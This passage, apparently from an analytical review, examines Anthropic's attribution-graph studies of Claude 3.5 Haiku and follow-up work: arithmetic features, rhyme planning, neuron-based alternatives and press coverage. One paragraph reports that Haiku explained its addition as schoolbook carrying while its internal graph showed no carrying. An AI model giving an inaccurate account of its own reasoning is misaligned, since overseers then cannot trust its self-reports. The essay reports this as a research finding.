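The exact answers were less convincing. With the "ends in 6" feature suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which may be because 9+9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt.

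The findings paper contains a better test. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", and Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as they expected. As in the Sacramento swap, the feature they put in implied a particular new answer. The test also shows that the model uses the feature outside arithmetic problems.

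The researchers also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before and showed no sign of carrying. Haiku's explanation apparently came from learning how people explain addition, not from access to its own computation.

The findings paper describes the journal experiment but not the unexpected 91. It also omits the methods paper's admission that Ameisen and colleagues made "numerous mistakes" when they labelled features in the usual way, from passages of text, before plotting the full grid of sums. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5, and they struggled to distinguish features that track size at different levels of precision. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer subjects, such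 as the many kinds of refusal.

The admission matters for the rest of the findings paper because most of its topics have no equivalent of the full grid. In the Dallas case, "Texas" may be an imprecise label, but swapping those features for California's changed the answer as expected, which gives the label some support. Labels without such an experiment are less secure.

Arora and colleagues had the same labelling problem when they repeated the addition study on Llama's neurons. One neuron separated sums ending in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly, yet its automatic description was about the word "and" in lists. A description based on ordinary text can miss what a neuron does in a particular task.

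### Lookup tables or a helix

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached a different description of addition at about the same time, by studying how models represent numbers. They found that the representation resembles a helix. As numbers increase, one part grows steadily, while other parts trace circles that repeat at fixed intervals, such as every 10.

A circle of this kind can add last digits without a lookup table. If the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart, with 0 at 0 degrees, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. The same rule works for any pair of digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a model kept much of its ability to add when they preserved only these parts of its representation.

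In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues considered this work complementary to theirs. They noted that some of their features resembled neurons from the other study, and that their features might not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They added that some important features, such as one for sums starting with 9, can't be described well as repeating waves.

In a more critical joint post that August, Lindsey, Ameisen and others observe that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information, but not for preserving how the pieces of that information relate. A smooth circle may therefore become a collection of separate entries, each correct for its own pair of digits, with nothing to show that they all follow one rule.

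The post links this to a more general limit of attribution graphs. Each graph is an "execution trace" of one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. The methods paper partly addresses this by examining the fixed connections between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. But these are transcoder features, so their connections would not restore a structure that the transcoder had broken up.

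The neuron study gives clearer evidence for the last-digit part of the finding than for the approximate-size part. Using all 10,000 sums, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose scores could identify sums with a given last digit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and either 0 or 1 is perfect, they found neurons at 0.1 or below, or at 0.9 or above, for every digit. As a control, they looked for neurons that track remainders after division by numbers sharing no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7. Those scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Neurons for the tens digit gave noisier patterns, and the researchers suspect that these neurons track the approximate size of the sum.

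Transcoder features, raw neurons and the helix account all support the idea that models handle the last digit and the approximate size separately and combine them late. All three also conflict with Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. The lookup table is less certain, because the neurons that Arora and colleagues list respond to properties of the sum, and none corresponds to "6 plus 9". The argument about thresholds applies to real neurons as well as to features, so some intermediate step probably exists, but it need not be a table.

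### The return to neurons

The repeats on Llama are part of a wider return to studying neurons directly. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons because many studies measured an MLP layer's output, after the model had mixed its neurons' signals together. On a test of grammatical agreement, using the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With their scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. They also criticise a comparison in the methods paper. Ameisen and colleagues removed weakly active neurons but did not report the simpler test of running their own tracing procedure on neurons instead of transcoder features.

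Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, which came from Anthropic's research programme for outside fellows in November 2026, also makes the case for neurons. Shone and Dunlap answer three objections: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They reply to the first that a neuron can make the same contribution in response to very different inputs. For instance, one Llama neuron adds the name "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

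They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They partly accept the objection about facts, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits the Dallas experiments, where "Austin" remained Llama's top answer after the researchers removed the "Dallas Texas" group.

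If Shone and Dunlap are right, one of the main reasons for training a cross-layer transcoder is much weaker, and its errors are harder to accept. The Haiku findings could still be right. The rest of the tracing procedure also works with neurons, so Anthropic could rerun the case studies on Haiku's own neurons, and the Dallas result suggests that at least some of the findings would hold. Findings that depend on the exact form of a feature, such as the lookup table, are less likely to hold.

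Neurons also have a practical drawback, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, because a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many of them for a person to interpret easily. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A graph of neurons may therefore represent a large model more faithfully than a graph of transcoder features, but be much harder to read.

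## Planning in rhymed verse, and how the findings were received

Haiku's way of writing rhymes interested both journalists and researchers, so a reader can follow a single claim from the findings paper to Anthropic's publicity, then the press, and finally tests on other models.

### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write this line by improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing a line that leads up to it. The researchers expected Haiku to improvise.

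The attribution graph for the word "rabbit" suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These in turn activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features later contribute to "say rabbit" features just before the final word.

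The planned word also seems to affect the words before it. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features excite features for comparisons, such as "like a". When the team suppressed "rabbit", Haiku switched to wording that suited "habit". This is the best evidence that Haiku plans the line around its rhyme, because storing a rhyme would not by itself change the middle of the line.

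To find out where the plan takes effect, the team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This affected the final word only at the line break. Suppression could hardly have worked elsewhere, since the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break. But activating "green" at other positions also had no effect, so the line break seems to have a special role.

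The team then activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One line printed among the successes ends in "hare", not "rabbit". The experiment shows that Haiku can write towards a word researchers supply, but not how often it picks such a word on its own.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about how often Haiku plans. They report in a footnote that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They offer two explanations without settling which is right: the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or Haiku may not always plan. Under the first explanation, planning could be Haiku's normal way of writing verse. Under the second, Haiku improvises much of the time, as the researchers had expected.

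### From the paper to the news

The wording of the claim varies even within the findings paper. In the case study, Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "often activates" features for candidate rhymes before writing a line. In the introduction, they write, without the word "often" or the footnote, that the model "plans its outputs ahead of time when writing lines of poetry".

In its public post, Anthropic stated the claim more broadly, writing that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". It called the couplet "powerful evidence" that models may think on much longer horizons than one word. In the couplet, "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line. Anthropic left out the caveat about half of the poems, but included a paragraph on the method's general limits. It warned that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, that some of the mechanisms may be artifacts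 of the tools, and that even a short prompt takes hours of human work to analyze. The post also names both papers and describes what each contains.

In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, Kahn (2025) limited the planning claim to "certain kinds of tasks", but he also wrote that the research resolved questions about how "probably most other LLMs" work. He named neither paper, but he covered a good deal of the methods paper's content. He described the cross-layer transcoder, called it an approximation, and explained that it can't capture the model's shifts of attention.

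Perrigo's report in *TIME*, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, opened with the couplet. He described the interventions in some detail, including one that the public post omits, in which the researchers suppressed the rhyme itself and the line ended in "jaguar". But he wrote that the tool showed "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. The error nodes in the team's graphs contradict this.

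VentureBeat interviewed Joshua Batson, the contact author for both papers, for *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. Batson said of planning that "this is probably happening all over the place" and called the poem the most compelling evidence the team had seen. He presented the claim about other contexts as a guess, but it goes well beyond what the case study tested.

| Account | Planned words found in only about half the poems | General limits of the method | Mention of the methods paper |
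|---|---|---|---|
| Findings paper | Yes, in a footnote | Yes | Cited throughout |
| Public post | No | Partial view, possible artifacts, slow analysis | Named and described |
| *Fortune* | No | Approximation, missing attention, slow analysis | Not named, but its tool is explained |
| *TIME* | No | Partial view, slow analysis | One of "two new papers", without a title |
| VentureBeat | No | Partial view, slow analysis | Linked, without a title |

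The general caveats probably reached the press through the public post. Perrigo and VentureBeat both quote its sentence about capturing "a fraction of the total computation", and VentureBeat attributes it to the researchers' "latest work". None of the three reports contains the caveat specific to poems, which the post left out. The division into two papers can't explain that omission, because the caveat is in a footnote in the same paper as the finding.

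Some coverage did identify the methods paper. *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (Waters, 2025), in the trade publication *Campus Technology*, gave the titles of both papers. In Fast Company Middle East, Batson called the poetry result a favourite, partly because it proves that the team's observation tools work. This repeats the microscope argument in a form that general readers have little chance of questioning.

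### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Emmanuel Ameisen, the first author of the methods paper, tested the claim on open models in April 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a stricter standard for what counts as planning. Earlier studies often counted a model as planning if researchers could read a future word from its internal state. But one could also predict the future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and nobody would call that planning.

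They require an internal representation of a future word or concept $t$ that meets two conditions. For an input of $n$ tokens:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context in which $t$ fits.

If a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and this later causes it to write "Austin", that is forward planning. It is backward planning only if "Austin" also helps to produce the intervening word "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was. Haiku's couplet appears to meet both conditions, since the "rabbit" features influenced "like" as well as the rhyme.

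Hanna and Ameisen traced five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders, so the bias specific to cross-layer transcoders does not affect their results.

The first test required planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on the next word, "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and it had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

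To test whether an "accountant" feature might just promote "an" directly, the researchers amplified the planning features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, which implies that the plan works partly through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of the same mechanisms but used them less reliably.

Couplets gave a different result. The researchers had a larger Qwen model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, then asked each of the five models to complete the couplets. The largest of the five rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Its graphs show little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features for the approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and pick up the sound it needs to rhyme with. This is close to the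 improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Their normal success rate was only about 60%, so this is reasonable evidence that the early features influence the later rhyme.

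To test for backward planning, the researchers took the lines that a model had written with and without the new rhyme activated, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model finish both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If activating the rhyme had led the model to write a line that prepared for it, the model should have been more likely to end that line with the rhyme. But it was about equally likely to produce the rhyme for either line, so the intervention had changed the middle of the line without making the new rhyme fit better.

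The researchers did find hints of shorter plans. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote a phrase such as "in the night". When they activated such features in simple prose stories, larger models were more likely to adapt the nearby words, though the results depended on the strength of the intervention.

These results don't refute the Haiku finding, because Haiku is a different model and planning in the Qwen family increased with size. Hanna and Ameisen also credit Lindsey and colleagues with the causal evidence their study builds on. But the study is a serious problem for the broader claim that language models plan their sentences. A model can write acceptable couplets with little backward planning, and the same model may plan for "an accountant" but not for a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models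 acquire planning piecemeal, depending on the task and on how much planning helps in training. That makes it more plausible that Haiku doesn't plan in some poems, although the transcoder could still have failed to capture the missing features.

Ameisen's role means the study was not an outside check, and Hanna did part of the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Still, a mostly negative result on one of the company's best-known findings is hard to attribute to favouritism.

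Other tests also found large differences between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break. The probes worked better in larger models in all three families. Ma and Rui then replaced parts of the internal state to test whether the models used that information. Only Gemma-3-27B did, so information about the rhyme can be present at the line break without affecting it. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more favourable and reports planning circuits in other models that parallel the ones in Haiku.

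Anthropic has also returned to the couplet with a tool that doesn't use a transcoder. Natural language autoencoders, which the company introduced in 2026, translate a model's internal state into an English description and then translate the description back. Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount the experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The description at the line break included an intention to end with "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, translated both versions back, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. This supports the idea that the line break matters, and it avoids the transcoder's faults. It is weaker evidence for backward planning, because a changed ending doesn't show that the model wrote the preceding words to fit it.

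### What researchers took up

The papers quickly led researchers to build software. The circuit-tracer library implements the method for open models and cites both papers, and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI released a separate library called Attribute. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, let people make graphs without setting up any software. Its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025, according to the joint post by Lindsey and colleagues. This is a sign of interest in the method, but it doesn't measure how many of the graphs led to a reliable finding.

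In the same post, Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath used the papers' central metaphor to argue that interpretability researchers should increasingly turn from "building microscopes", their historical focus, to "biology", the study of particular models for practical insight. They wrote that the existing microscopes, "while imperfect, are sufficient to answer many important questions", and gave the Haiku case studies as an example of what such work could achieve.

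A good argument for this position is that researchers can refine a tool indefinitely without learning which of its faults matter, and using it is one way to find out. The authors wanted that experience to guide later methods. But they also acknowledge in the post that error nodes are often so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits. Work on unfaithful transcoders the following year gave another reason for caution. The rhyme studies suggest, as a compromise, that studying particular models with an imperfect tool is worthwhile when researchers also have an intervention that could prove them wrong.

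The post's references also show how readers can confuse the two papers. Its contributors generally cite Ameisen and colleagues for the transcoder and Lindsey and colleagues for the case studies. But as an example of an unusually detailed hypothesis, they cite "the addition analysis in Lindsey et al.", although the main analysis of addition is in the methods paper.

One reader of Anthropic's public post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, found it "slightly concerning" that an evaluation of the features had an error rate of around 10%, but was willing to see how the method performed where there were more external ways to check it. Another suggested that a model inventing reasons for an answer could be a special case of planning, since in both cases it starts from the ending and works out how to get there. Lindsey and colleagues describe both as working backwards, but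 the two case studies do not show that they share a mechanism.

### How philosophers used the papers

Philosophers have drawn on the papers to argue about what AI models understand and what counts as explaining them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, take most of their evidence about Haiku from the findings paper. They argue that people who rely on a model, such as doctors, need to know whether it reached an answer by a trustworthy process. In their view, asking what a model understands means asking how it is organised internally.

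In one of their main examples, Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Its top answer was "visual disturbances". The graph shows an intermediate step, which a direct association between the words would not have needed. Her symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activate features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's top answer changed to "decreased appetite", which fits a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts.

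Queloz and Beckmann treat this as evidence of the kind of organisation that understanding requires, because the connections in the model match real connections between the disease and its symptoms. They cite both papers for the tracing technique and note that a graph only approximates the model. They conclude that one graph of one inference can justify trust in that type of diagnosis, but not in the model's medical judgement generally.

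The known bias of cross-layer transcoders is unlikely to explain the preeclampsia step, and the switch to a rival diagnosis is further evidence for that step. The graph is less reliable as a complete account of the reasoning, because it may have missed other routes to the same answer. That possibility fits their larger argument that models reach answers through many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. They support this argument with the direct path from Dallas to Austin and the separate paths for adding numbers, for which they cite both papers.

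Šekrst and Geld take a problem from the methods paper and a solution from the findings paper. They mainly criticize the natural language autoencoder, but they see a similar weakness in the cross-layer transcoder. They argue that the transcoder is a substitute for the model, and that researchers treat it as faithful if its outputs match the model's. Two different mechanisms can give identical outputs in every test, so a match can't show that the transcoder works the same way as the model.

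The toy networks showed that the principle is right, but the objection that researchers looked only at outputs leaves out part of the methods paper. Ameisen and colleagues also tested mechanistic faithfulness, and the imperfect results of those tests are a better basis for criticism.

Šekrst and Geld point to the findings paper's swap of Texas for California, a test that a wrong explanation would probably have failed. They call this the best available standard, but note that the features the researchers changed still came from the transcoder.

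They also complain that Anthropic announced its autoencoders carelessly in 2026, although they consider the technical paper careful. They point out that many scholars in the humanities and social sciences read only announcements. The 2025 post on circuit tracing was more candid about the method's limits, but it did not mention that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems.
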